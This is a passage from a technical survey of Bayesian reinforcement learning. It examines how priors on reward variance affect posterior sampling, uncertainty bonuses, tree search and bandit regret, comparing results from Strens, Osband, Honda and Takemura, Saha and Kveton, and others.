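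The added noise can also make an impossible plan look good. In one of their examples, the agent can loop back to the same state or move to the goal, and either action costs 1. Looping forever cannot be optimal, because the value of looping would have to equal itself minus 1. Gaussian noise turns this contradiction into an error of size 1, which is unlikely but possible, and the error stays the same however high a value the agent assigns to looping. Their prior has a standard deviation of 10 for each value. After the agent has seen both rewards, the posterior probability that looping is best is still 79 per cent for ε = 2 and 60 per cent for ε = 0.5, but only 0.01 per cent for ε = 0.2.

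Ho and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some policy never reaches the goal, and they note that discounting would limit the harm. Every path in Deep Sea reaches the bottom row, so the inferior choices there have a different cause, a noise level that stays fixed however much data the agent collects. Under Strens's prior, the assumed noise on a constant reward falls as σ0/√(n + 1), so caution reduces the agent's reward mainly in the first few tries.

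## Planning and exploring with a posterior over rewards

A prior on rewards affects what an agent does only through the algorithm that plans with the resulting posterior. Ideally the agent would solve the BAMDP exactly, but the planning tree is too large except in small problems. Practical algorithms instead draw an MDP from the posterior and act on it, add a bonus for uncertainty, or search a small part of the planning tree. A bad prior on σ harms each of them in a different way.

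### Strens's algorithm

Strens has the agent draw one MDP from its posterior and behave as if that MDP were the true one. The method is now called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. At the start of each trial, the agent does the following:

1. For each state-action pair, it draws σ from the posterior, which depends on the rewards seen so far through n and S.
2. It draws the mean reward from a normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance σ²/n, using the σ it has just drawn.
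3. It draws the transition probabilities. Strens allows only the next states already seen from that pair, plus one unseen state picked at random.
4. It solves the resulting MDP by dynamic programming, starting from the values for its best single estimate of the MDP to save time.
5. It follows the optimal policy for the drawn MDP until the trial ends, then draws again.

For a pair it has never tried, the agent draws from the prior.

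The agent has to draw σ before the mean because the formula for the mean contains σ. Over many draws, the sampled means follow the Student-t distribution derived earlier. Since dynamic programming uses only the mean rewards, the agent could skip σ and draw each mean directly from that t distribution. But it can't safely replace the draw of σ with a single estimate, such as the sample standard deviation, because the sampled means would then have the thin tails of a normal distribution, and the agent would rarely retry an action after a few misleading rewards.

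In *Thompson Sampling with a Mixture Prior* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022), the agent first draws a component according to its posterior probability and then draws the parameters from that component. If the components are conjugate, each update stays simple. A mixture prior could combine one component for nearly constant rewards with another for noisy rewards.

### Keeping one hypothesis for a whole trial

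Strens's main departure from earlier sampling methods was to keep each sampled MDP for many steps. Suppose a trial lasts ten steps, an untried reward lies ten steps away, and at every step walking towards it is optimal in half of the MDPs in the posterior. An agent that keeps one MDP for the whole trial reaches the reward in half of its trials. An agent that samples a new MDP at every step has to draw a favourable one ten times in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 trials.

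The disadvantage of keeping one hypothesis for a whole trial is that the agent ignores what it learns during the trial. In the earlier two-step problem, where A always gives 0.6 and B always gives either 1 or 0, an agent that draws one hypothesis for both steps either takes B twice, for an expected total of 1.0, or takes A twice, for 1.2, which averages to 1.1. Drawing again before the second step raises the average to 1.225, and the Bayes-optimal plan gives 1.3. Keeping a hypothesis helps when the agent needs several coordinated steps to learn anything, but lowers expected reward when a single step is enough.

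### Strens's experiments

Strens tested the algorithm on the Chain and Loop problems, which appeared earlier, and on a third problem called the Maze. In the Maze, the agent collects up to three flags and carries them to a goal, where it earns a reward of 1 for each flag. It slips sideways with probability 0.1. The maze has 33 squares and eight possible combinations of collected flags, which gives 264 states.

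The strongest baseline, heuristic dynamic programming, solves its single best estimate of the MDP and acts on that solution, but sometimes takes the least-tried action instead. The other baselines learn action values without a model. Strens copied the results for interval estimation and Bayesian Q-learning from an earlier paper. The table shows the average reward in successive phases of learning. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in Chain and Loop and 20,000 in Maze.

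| Method | Chain, phase 1 | Chain, phase 2 | Loop, phase 1 | Maze, phase 1 | Maze, phase 2 | Maze, phase 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with some random actions | 1,594 | 1,597 | 337 | 655 | 1,135 | 1,147 |
| Interval estimation Q-learning | 2,344 | 2,557 | 264 | 269 | 253 | – |
| Bayesian Q-learning | 1,697 | 2,417 | 326 | 818 | 1,100 | – |
| Heuristic dynamic programming | 2,855 | 3,450 | 314 | 1,508 | 1,800 | 1,856 |
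| Strens's algorithm | 3,158 | 3,611 | 377 | 750 | 1,763 | 1,864 |
| Optimal policy | 3,677 | 3,677 | 400 | 1,860–1,900 (estimate) | 1,860–1,900 | 1,860–1,900 |

Strens's algorithm did best in the early phases of the Chain and Loop problems. In the Maze, it collected only half as much reward as the heuristic method in the first phase and was only slightly ahead by the eighth. Strens also told the agent which squares in the Maze were next to each other, so the comparison with the copied results is not entirely fair.

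The reward prior may explain the slow start. With four actions in each of 264 states, the agent begins with 1,056 untried state-action pairs and draws a separate mean reward for each. Under Strens's prior, about 1 per cent of those draws are more than 5σ0 above μ0, so every early hypothesis contains around ten imaginary rewards of that size, which the agent then tries to reach. In the Maze it drew a new hypothesis at least every 24 steps, so its targets kept changing. Strens didn't vary σ0 or test the algorithm with known rewards, either of which would have shown how much of the delay came from the prior.

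### RiverSwim and random MDPs

In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) gave the method its current name and first regret bound. They compared it with UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favourable MDP still consistent with the data. Their agent used a normal-gamma prior over rewards, with μ = σ² = 1 and a pseudocount of 1, and a Dirichlet prior over transitions, with a starting count of 1/S for each of the S next states.

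One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left, with the current, always works and leads to a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger. The other test used random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Osband and colleagues ran each test with a reset every 20 steps and again without resets, and averaged the total regret over 20 simulations of 10,000 steps.

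| Problem | PSRL | UCRL2 | UCRL2's regret as a multiple of PSRL's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

The RiverSwim results are better evidence than the random MDP results, because the random MDPs were drawn from PSRL's own prior. The random MDPs also fall outside the theory, since Osband and colleagues prove their bound for rewards between 0 and 1, and rewards drawn from a normal-gamma prior can be far larger than 1. UCRL2's regret in the first row was about 6 per step, whereas rewards between 0 and 1 would limit it to 1 per step.

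Even in RiverSwim, the prior helps PSRL to explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting μ0 to 1 centres the belief about every untried action on the highest possible reward. The gap between μ0 and a reward of 0 also keeps the noise estimate high. The paper gives three numbers for a prior with four parameters, but a natural reading is κ0 = 1 and a0 = b0 = 1/2. After ten rewards of 0, the belief about the mean is then centred on 0.09 with a scale of 0.13, and almost half of the updated b comes from the gap. With these parameters, an untried action has no expected reward because its t distribution has only one degree of freedom, but PSRL still works because it only needs to sample from the distribution.

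### Bonuses for uncertain rewards

Another approach is to plan in the mean MDP and add a bonus to the reward of each uncertain state-action pair. Many bonuses depend only on n, the number of times the agent has tried the pair. Sorg and colleagues use two of these as baselines, β/n and β/√n. The first has a guarantee for known rewards and Dirichlet beliefs about transitions. Neither bonus depends on the rewards observed, so after five tries it is the same whether those rewards were nearly equal or very different.

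Sorg and colleagues compute the bonus from the posterior instead. Let u_R(s, a) be the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the mean reward, and u_P(s′ | s, a) that of its belief about a transition probability. The bonus is

βR u_R(s, a) + βP √( Σ u_P(s′ | s, a)² )

where the sum runs over next states, and the constants βR and βP set how much the agent explores. u_R is different from σ. It goes to zero as the agent learns the mean, however noisy the rewards are.

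In the two-step problem, the transitions are known and u_R is 0.5 for action B, so the agent tries B if 0.5 + 0.5βR > 0.6, or βR > 0.2. One try reduces u_R to zero. But the bonus doesn't depend on the horizon, so the agent would also try B with only one choice left, when it should take A.

For a normal-gamma belief, u_R is √(b/[κ(a − 1)]) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. After rewards of 2, 4 and 3 in the earlier example, it is 0.90. Strens's prior has a0 = 1, so every untried pair gets an infinite bonus, which becomes finite after one reward under the normal-gamma update. The agent would therefore have to try every action it could reach at least once. Sorg and colleagues' theory excludes this case because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean and requires a finite variance.

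Sorg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a version of the algorithm acts nearly optimally for the true MDP on all but a limited number of steps. The limit depends on how many samples are needed to make each bonus small. If σ is known, the number needed for the reward part is proportional to σ². The proof requires extreme constants. With five states and γ = 0.95, βP has to be 95 times βR. In their experiments, they tuned the constants instead.

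On the Chain problem, with separate Dirichlet beliefs for each state-action pair, their agent with its own bonus collected a total reward of 3,465 in the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. The β/√n bonus gave 3,462, the β/n bonus gave 3,430, and planning in the mean MDP with no bonus gave 3,078. The standard errors were 20 to 50, so the results for the three bonuses are indistinguishable.

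The variance bonus did much better in Hunt the Wumpus, where the agent can learn about one place from what it observes in another. The agent explores a dark 4 × 4 cave that contains pits and a monster, and has one arrow. Killing the monster gives a reward of 1, and most other steps give −0.01. A breeze or a smell is a sign of danger in a neighbouring square. Over 500 caves, the average reward was 0.508 with the variance bonus, 0.293 with β/n, 0.291 with β/√n and 0.266 with no bonus. When β was large, the β/√n agent spent most of its time on safe actions it had rarely tried, such as turning in circles, and learned nothing about the cave from them.

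These results support only the transition half of the formula, because the agent knew the reward function in Hunt the Wumpus, and the priors that Sorg and colleagues describe for the Chain problem concern only the transitions. Support for the reward half comes from the theorem.

### What a collapsed σ does to exploration

If the posterior for σ concentrates at zero, u_R is also zero, and so is the bonus for any value of βR. Posterior sampling also fails, because every draw of the mean is the same.

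The earlier risky action gives 100 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. If its first five rewards were all 0, the agent needs a bonus above 1 to try it again, because it knows that a safe action always gives 1.

| Prior on σ | u_R after five zeros | βR needed to try again | Chance that a sampled mean is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with σ kept at or above 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1,300 | 1 in 14 billion |
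| Strens's prior, σ0 = 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Strens's prior, σ0 = 10 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 30 per cent |

(The rows for Strens's prior use the exact update with a flat prior on μ.)

In the middle row, posterior sampling eventually returns to the risky action. A bonus agent with βR = 1 never does, because it chooses deterministically and learns nothing new from the safe action. A prior that makes σ too small therefore harms bonus methods more than posterior sampling.

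A bonus based on counts avoids the collapse because it does not depend on the rewards. With a bonus of 8/√n on the risky action and none on the safe one, the agent would try the risky action 64 times before giving up, and the chance that none of those tries gives a reward of 100 is only 4 per cent. But the agent would also take 64 tries to give up on an action that always gave 0, and a designer would have to know roughly how large the rewards could be to choose the 8.

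In an MDP, uncertainty about transitions can partly hide the problem. Suppose there are five possible next states, each with a starting count of 1, and the agent has tried a state-action pair five times and reached the same state each time. The square root in the formula has fallen only from 0.37 to 0.23, so the agent may return to the pair to learn where it leads and discover by accident that its rewards vary. This can't happen in a bandit, which has only one state.

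### Tree search with unknown rewards

BAMCP, the search algorithm of Guez and colleagues, comes closer to solving the BAMDP. It simulates many futures from the current hyperstate, concentrating on promising actions, and averages the results in a tree. It uses a shortcut called root sampling, which draws one MDP at the start of each simulation instead of updating the belief inside the tree.

The shortcut gives the right beliefs because each simulation follows the branches that match the rewards its drawn MDP produces. In the two-step problem, half of the simulations draw an MDP in which action B always gives 1. Only those simulations can reach the branch where B has just given 1, so the plan for that branch uses the correct posterior. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the proof, which requires that the choice of action at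 each point in the tree doesn't depend on which MDP the simulation drew.

Guez and colleagues assume that rewards are known. Schulze and Evans (2018) drop that assumption in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They sample the reward parameters along with the transition parameters and record each observed reward in the simulated history, so the tree branches on rewards as well as states.

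With Gaussian rewards, the simulation has to generate noisy rewards from both the drawn mean and σ, whereas posterior sampling uses only the mean. If the simulation returned the mean itself, the search would plan as if a single try revealed the mean exactly. In the noisy version of the two-step problem with σ = 1, it would value trying B first at 1.30 instead of 1.15 and wrongly choose it over taking A twice, which is worth 1.20. Noisy real-valued rewards also almost never repeat, so the planner has to group them, for example into intervals, or each simulation would start a new branch.

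Guez and colleagues reduce the computation needed for sampling by generating parameters only for the state-action pairs that a simulation reaches, which made the search 35 times faster on a maze. An agent could sample σ and the mean in the same way. On the Loop problem, BAMCP collected a total reward of 387.6 in 1,000 steps, while Strens reported 377 for his agent. The scores aren't directly comparable, because BAMCP knew the rewards and Strens's agent had to learn them.

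Searching over beliefs has the clearest advantage when the agent must give up reward to gain information. In Schulze and Evans's problem, the agent always receives its reward but must accept a penalty to observe it. Posterior sampling never chooses to observe the reward, because it plans as if the sampled MDP were true and so gives no value to further information. A bonus method that plans in a single optimistic MDP never does so either. BAMCP accounts for how observing a reward now improves later choices, and it finds the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations goes to infinity. With a realistic number of simulations, it observed rewards far too seldom because the simulations made poor use of what they had learned. Schulze and Evans had to change how the simulations learn before the method worked well on small problems.

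### Posterior sampling in 2025 and 2026

Of these methods, posterior sampling has the most developed theory. Osband and colleagues based their proof on the fact that, given the data so far, the true MDP and the drawn MDP have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is the same in both on average. The expected regret in an episode is therefore the average amount by which the drawn MDP overstates the value of the policy the agent follows. Following that policy produces data about the states and actions that determine its value, so the overstatement shrinks.

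Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the unmodified algorithm's regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the leading term is of order √(SAH³K), smaller than the 2013 bound by a factor of √S. The new result allows any joint prior over rewards and transitions, including one in which a reward in one state is evidence about rewards in another. It also allows the reward to depend on the next state, as in the Chain problem.

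In Goo and Hong's proof, errors about rewards add only H√(SAK) to the regret bound, which is smaller than the transition term by a factor of √H. This suggests that learning the rewards adds little regret beyond that from learning the transitions, but it depends on their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For Gaussian rewards, the same calculation would multiply the reward term by σ, so the reward term could be the larger one once σ exceeded about √H.

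The theorem also averages over MDPs drawn from the agent's own prior. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, the algorithm can still learn slowly on particular MDPs under such a bound. Some modified versions add optimism to protect against this. The theorem doesn't cover improper priors, such as a uniform one on σ, because it is impossible to draw an MDP from them. A bound averaged over Gaussian reward models also doesn't apply to an action that usually gives 0 and occasionally gives 100.

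Other recent work changes what the agent samples. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proved a regret bound for joint Gaussian-process priors over rewards and transitions. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, put Gaussian beliefs directly on the Q-values, so their agent never samples or solves an MDP. Their regret bound is larger than the known lower bound by a factor of H, ignoring logarithms.

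In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) say PSRL had mostly been studied in theory because, in large problems, it is hard to represent the posterior and to solve the drawn MDP. They used language models for both tasks. One model draws a plausible description of the environment from a written summary of the agent's knowledge, another acts on that description, and a third revises the summary after each episode. In a test with random transitions, regret kept growing at a constant rate with GPT-4o (2024), but with o1-mini (2024), a stronger reasoning model, it was about the same as for ordinary PSRL. Performance still got worse as the number of states and actions grew.

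A written summary can express reward beliefs that no conjugate prior can, such as "this action usually gives nothing but might occasionally give 100". But Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that the summary isn't a true Bayesian posterior, so no formula determines how much doubt should remain after five identical rewards.

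## What the variance prior does to regret

The most precise results on variance priors concern bandits, where only the rewards are unknown. Honda and Takemura studied Thompson sampling with Gaussian rewards, a flat prior on each action's mean, and a prior on σ proportional to σ^(−1−2α), which is the σ^(−k) family described earlier with k = 1 + 2α. They proved that the agent's long-run regret depends on the sign of α, and is lower when α is negative. A uniform prior on σ has α = −1/2, so it gives the lower regret. This is surprising because the same prior makes the agent falsely certain after three equal rewards.

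### The best possible rate when σ is unknown

Regret here means the expected loss on one fixed bandit, not an average over a prior. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try inferior actions to find out that they are inferior. Honda and Takemura's benchmark is a lower bound that Burnetas and Katehakis proved in 1996 for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every Gaussian bandit. If an inferior action has standard deviation σ and its mean is lower than the best by Δ, it must eventually contribute at least

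Δ ln T / [½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²)]

to the regret after T steps. An agent that knew σ could bring this down to (2σ²/Δ) ln T. With Δ = 1 and σ = 1, the two coefficients of ln T are 2.9 and 2. With σ = 0.1 they are 0.43 and 0.02, so not knowing σ is relatively most expensive when an action's rewards hardly vary. A few low, similar rewards are then strong evidence of a low mean if the agent knows σ. If it doesn't, they could also have come from a wide distribution with a high mean.

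### The threshold at α = 0

Honda and Takemura proved that Thompson sampling reaches this best possible rate for every α below 0. At α = 0, the coefficient of ln T in the regret can be larger than optimal, and for α above 0, the regret can grow as a power of T.

The proof of the two failures makes the problem easier for the agent, which has only two actions and already knows everything about the inferior one. Even so, at α = 0 the coefficient of ln T in its regret does not shrink with the inferior action's σ, whereas the best possible coefficient goes to zero with that σ. For α above 0, following the proof through with two initial tries of the better action gives regret of at least order T^((k − 1)/k).

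Suppose the better action has a mean reward of 1 and σ = 1, and the agent knows that the other action always gives 0.5. The first three rewards from the better action happen to be −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent tries the better action again.

| Prior uniform on | α | k | Average wait after the three rewards | Long-run regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
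| σ² | −1 | −1 | no posterior until a fourth reward | best possible rate |
| σ | −1/2 | 0 | 190 steps | best possible rate |
| log σ (reference prior) | 0 | 1 | 15,000 steps | can exceed the best possible rate |
| ψ = 1/σ (Jeffreys prior) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.1 million steps | can grow at least as fast as √T |
| τ = 1/σ² | 1 | 3 | 75 million steps | can grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) |

These agents have all seen the same rewards and estimate the mean as 0. They differ only in how much probability they give to a large σ. After such similar rewards, a mean above 0.5 is plausible only if σ is large.

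### Why the sign of α decides it

The agent tries the neglected action again only when it draws a mean above 0.5 from its posterior. That posterior is a Student-t distribution, and when S is small, the probability of such a draw is proportional to S^((n − 1)/2 + α). The average wait is the inverse of this probability, so

average wait ∝ S^(−(n − 1)/2 − α)

density of S near zero ∝ S^((n − 3)/2)

The second line is a property of Gaussian samples. The expected wait is the integral over S of the product of the two lines. That product is S^(−1−α), and its integral near zero is finite only if α is below 0.

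The number of rewards n cancels out because two effects balance exactly. A larger sample is less likely to have a tiny S, but it makes the agent more confident when S is tiny. Trying every action more times at the start therefore does not change the threshold.

With three rewards, for example, a tenfold smaller S is ten times less likely. Under the reference prior it also makes the wait ten times longer, so each further factor of ten adds the same amount to the expected loss. The number of such factors that fit within the time horizon grows like ln T, so the total does too. Under the Jeffreys prior the wait gets 32 times longer, so rarer samples contribute more. Under a uniform prior on σ the wait gets only 3.2 times longer, and the contributions shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

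A value of α just below 0 is formally sufficient but not a good choice. One of the constants in Honda and Takemura's bound is about 3 for a uniform prior on σ, but it grows like 1/|α| as α approaches 0, so it is about 100 at α = −0.01. Very negative values also have a drawback, because the agent needs more rewards before it has a posterior. Honda and Takemura's algorithm first tries each action four times under a uniform prior on σ and five times under a uniform prior on σ².

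The guarantee is also informative mainly in the very long run, because the bound allows an extra term of order (ln T)^(4/5), which grows only slightly more slowly than ln T. After a million steps, ln T is 13.8 and (ln T)^(4/5) is 8.2, before counting the constants. The theorem alone is little help in judging which prior is best over a few thousand steps.

### Rare, very bad runs

In the example, the better action's first three rewards are that close together and average below 0.5 in only about one run in 50,000. Honda and Takemura stress that the reference and Jeffreys priors have high expected regret because of enormous losses in a small fraction of runs, and that these priors usually perform well otherwise. They call the priors "risky" rather than bad, and expect them to do well by a standard that only requires good results with high probability.

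The risk may hardly matter to someone who runs thousands of small bandits over a short horizon and cares about the total loss, since the length of each run limits its loss. For a single long deployment, a one-in-50,000 chance of ignoring the best action for a million steps may be a good reason to choose another prior, especially as the safer prior needs only a few more early tries.

The same pattern appears outside the Gaussian model. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits*, Lee, Honda and colleagues (2023) studied rewards with a Pareto distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the variance can be infinite. The Jeffreys prior again leads to regret of at least order √T on some bandits, while more conservative priors reach the best possible rate. They also simulated a four-action bandit 100,000 times. Regret in the worst 0.05 per cent of runs was much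 lower under a conservative prior than under the Jeffreys or reference prior. The reference prior's average regret was close to the conservative prior's, although the theory shows that the reference prior can fail. An experiment with a few hundred runs could easily have missed the difference in the worst runs.

### Gaussian rewards and equal rewards

If rewards are Gaussian, with no rounding, the uniform prior on σ is safe and the prior uniform in ψ is dangerous. The warnings by Strens and by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues against a uniform prior on σ are therefore mistaken in this case. That prior's tendency to overestimate the noise, which looked like a defect earlier, protects the agent by making it retry actions that have done badly so far. Without its exponential factor, Strens's prior would be the worst in the table.

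This doesn't contradict the collapse under equal rewards, because the theorem relies on the density of S near zero. Under a Gaussian model, exact ties have probability zero, and near-ties are rare enough for the expected wait to be finite. If a sensor rounds rewards to whole numbers, exact ties become possible and near-ties disappear, since three rewards are then either all equal, with S = 0, or have S of at least 2/3.

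In the same example with rounded rewards, the better action's first three rewards are all 0 about 1.4 per cent of the time. Under a uniform prior on σ, the posterior then puts all its probability on a mean of 0, and the agent never tries the action again. It loses 0.5 at every later step, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.007 per step. This makes the regret proportional to T, which is worse than any entry in the table.

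Among priors of this form, no choice of α is safe when rewards can repeat exactly, because a long enough run of equal rewards has positive probability and causes an infinite wait. Lowering α or adding initial tries makes the failure rarer by requiring a longer run, but doesn't prevent it. A safe choice does exist for Gaussian rewards.

### Truncating the spread

Lee and colleagues changed the sampling step instead of the prior. Their version of Thompson sampling replaces S with 1 whenever S is below 1, then draws the mean from the usual t distribution. For Gaussian rewards, they proved that this achieves the best possible rate for every k up to 2, including the reference and Jeffreys priors.

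In the example with rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, truncation cuts the average wait from 15,000 steps to 6 under the reference prior, and from 1.1 million to 9 under the Jeffreys prior. Truncation also works for exact ties, because it makes no difference whether S was 0.0002 or 0. The proof covers only Gaussian rewards, but the same mechanism stops the agent from abandoning an action after a tie in this example.

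Truncation works much like Strens's prior. Strens's posterior adds σ0² to S, while truncation raises S to at least 1. After a run of equal rewards, Strens's prior with σ0 = 1 and a flat prior on μ gives exactly the same belief about the mean as truncation with k = 3. Both methods also have the weakness that someone has to choose the constant. The 1 is in squared units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by 100 changes the algorithm.

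If an action has σ = 0.01, S takes about 10,000 tries to reach 1. Until then, the agent's uncertainty about the mean after n tries is roughly 1/n, so it needs about 100 tries to distinguish means that differ by 0.01. An agent that knew σ would need only a handful. If rewards are in the thousands, a minimum of 1 may be too small to prevent a long wait. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns the limit of large T, but a practical agent needs a minimum that suits its rewards.

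Lee and colleagues tested the method on a bandit with six Gaussian actions and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The means were 10, 9, 8, 7, −1 and 0, the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 2.8, and the best action was the noisiest. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the uniform prior on σ had the lowest regret, and the reference and Jeffreys priors did worse, as the theory predicts. With truncation, the reference prior improved significantly and seemed to reach the best possible rate.

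The lower bound on regret for this bandit is about 18 ln T, compared with 4.3 ln T if the agent knew every σ. More than half of the 18 comes from the two actions with means of −1 and 0, which look hopeless. The agent can rule them out after a few tries, but each try adds 10 or 11 to its regret, and without knowing σ it cannot be quite sure that a low average isn't the result of enormous noise. This extra regret comes from the broad variance prior, and an agent with good information about σ would avoid it.

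In a second test, also with six actions, the rewards were spread evenly over intervals of unknown position and width. The priors ranked in the same order, and the theoretical threshold was again k = 1. For this model, Lee and colleagues explicitly give the regret exponent as (k − 1)/k and note that a prior with k above 2 can have regret larger than √T. They recommend a k between 0 and 1 even with truncation, because smaller values require more initial tries and larger ones can cause high regret before the asymptotic guarantee takes effect.

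### Learning unequal variances with a gamma prior

Saha and Kveton instead assumed that the designer has useful prior information. Their algorithm, VarTS, is Thompson sampling with a separate normal-gamma belief for each action. In their example of film recommendations, viewers tend to agree about a classic and disagree about a film for a niche audience, so the agent needs far fewer ratings to judge the classic.

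They bounded the regret averaged over bandits drawn from the agent's own prior. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound for K actions and T steps is

√(T ln T) × √( Σ [b0/(a0 − 1)] ln(1 + T/κ0) )

where the sum runs over the actions and each action can have its own parameters. The fraction b0/(a0 − 1) is the prior mean of σ², so the bound falls when the designer expects less noise. It also falls when κ0 rises, meaning that the designer is surer of the means. Honda and Takemura's theorem cannot show either benefit because it assumes no prior information. But their guarantee holds for each Gaussian bandit separately, while an average over the prior can hide bad performance on bandits that the prior considers unlikely.

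The bound is more useful for showing these relationships than for predicting regret. In Saha and Kveton's Gaussian experiment, with ten actions and 2,000 steps, the full formula gives a bound of about 1,160, roughly the regret from choosing actions at random. The bound is also infinite when a0 = 1, as in Strens's prior.

In the experiments, Saha and Kveton drew 1,000 random bandits for each setting:

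- With binary rewards, VarTS did about as well as Thompson sampling with a Beta(1, 1) prior, even though its Gaussian model was wrong.
- With rewards spread between 0 and 1 and about a tenth of the variance, VarTS did better than the Beta version, which can't learn that the noise is small.
- With Gaussian rewards, VarTS was close to the best method, a rule of thumb called UCB1-Tuned that has no proven guarantee. All the others had at least 50 per cent more regret.

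The advantage of VarTS grew with the number of actions. With 32 actions, every other method had at least twice the regret of VarTS on Gaussian rewards and at least five times its regret on the low-variance rewards.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the variance prior. The true means tended to rise with the action's index, from about 0.09 for the first of ten actions to 0.91 for the last. VarTS received this information through its prior, while the other Thompson sampling methods started with the same prior for every action. Much of VarTS's lead, and probably most of the lead's growth with the number of actions, could come from this information about which actions were likely to be best. A fairer test would give every method the same prior on the means and vary only the prior on σ.

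Saha and Kveton also test a method they call TS20, which they implement as VarTS with μ0 = 0, κ0 = 0 and a0 = b0 = 1/2. This is exactly the update for Strens's prior with σ0 = 1 and a flat prior on μ. TS20 finished in the middle group on binary rewards, behind VarTS and the Beta version, and beat UCB1-Tuned on the low-variance rewards. It did respectably even though its σ0 was too large, since rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

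Strens's prior also avoids the infinite expected wait. However small S is, σ0² keeps the t distribution wide enough for the agent to return in a reasonable time. This argument covers any fixed number of rewards, but a full proof of logarithmic regret would also require summing the waits over all numbers of rewards.

### Several states: Markovian bandits

A bandit is an MDP with one state, so the failures above also occur in some MDPs, but the guarantees do not automatically extend to MDPs with several states. Posterior sampling in an MDP keeps each draw for a whole episode, so if episodes last 20 steps, a wait of a million draws takes 20 million steps. The agent may also return to a neglected action for other reasons, such as uncertainty about where it leads. No theorem yet seems to establish which values of α are safe in an MDP with several states. Goo and Hong's recent bound doesn't settle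 this, because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and averages over a proper prior.

In a Markovian bandit, each action has its own state, which changes only when the agent takes that action. In *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits* (2021), Gast, Gaujal and Khun compared ordinary posterior sampling with a version that exploits this structure. For the structured version, they proved a regret bound that holds on average over any prior, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

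Gast and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward prior has the wrong form. They drew 16 random problems, each with binary rewards and three actions with four states each. One agent used the correct Beta prior and another used a normal-gamma prior with μ0 = 0, κ0 = 1 and a0 = b0 = 1/2. They ran each agent five times on each problem, for 3,000 episodes averaging 100 steps.

The correct prior gave lower regret, but the wrong one raised regret relatively little for structured posterior sampling and more for the ordinary version. This is probably because the structured agent has more data for each belief. It needs only 12 reward beliefs, one for each state of each action. An ordinary agent treats every combination of the three actions' states as a separate state, which gives 64 states and 192 beliefs, so each belief depends on its prior for longer. Some runs were far worse than the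 average, especially with the wrong prior, but 80 runs are too few to measure how often that happens.

The experiment provides little evidence about the collapse at zero because it used a normal-gamma prior, which protects against it. Two of the four states in each chain always give a reward of 0, so S stays at zero there, and a uniform prior on σ would have collapsed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a Gaussian model can handle binary rewards if its variance prior protects against collapse, but it doesn't show that the choice of variance prior is unimportant.

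Gast and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover Gaussian rewards and suggest repairing the proof with an inequality for light-tailed rewards. That inequality needs a known upper limit on σ. The agent in their experiment uses a normal-gamma prior, which gives some probability to every positive σ, so the repair would not cover that agent without further work.

### Misspecified priors in deep Q-learning

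In large problems, a neural network often estimates the value of each action directly. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) examines the assumptions behind Bayesian versions of this method, called deep Q-learning. The paper is also a chapter of van der Vaart's Delft thesis, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its priors are on the network's weights, not on the variance of the rewards, so it bears only indirectly on the choice of α.

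In this method, σ describes the spread of temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between the network's estimate for an action and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Most Bayesian methods treat these errors as Gaussian noise with a σ that the designer sets by hand. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested the errors of trained agents and rejected a Gaussian distribution in every environment, even when they fitted its mean and standard deviation to the data. The error distributions also differed so much in shape between environments that no single alternative would fit them all.

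In a deterministic environment with a deterministic optimal policy, the errors are deterministic too. If an agent tried to learn σ from errors that had all gone to zero, it would face the same problem as a bandit agent with equal rewards.

The main experiment compared agents that used the correct posterior with agents that used a sharpened one. If the model and prior were right, sharpening should hurt performance, particularly by reducing exploration. Instead, it improved performance on four simple video games. In the extreme case, each network in the agent's ensemble used only its most probable weights, and the agent still outperformed the full posterior, even on Deep Sea, a test of exploration.

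Better priors reduced the discrepancy. The weights of trained networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as does a Laplace prior, which gave higher rewards. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks did better still, and nearly closed the gap between the sharpened and the full posterior in three of the four games. However, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the benefit of sharpening may also depend on how an algorithm approximates the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

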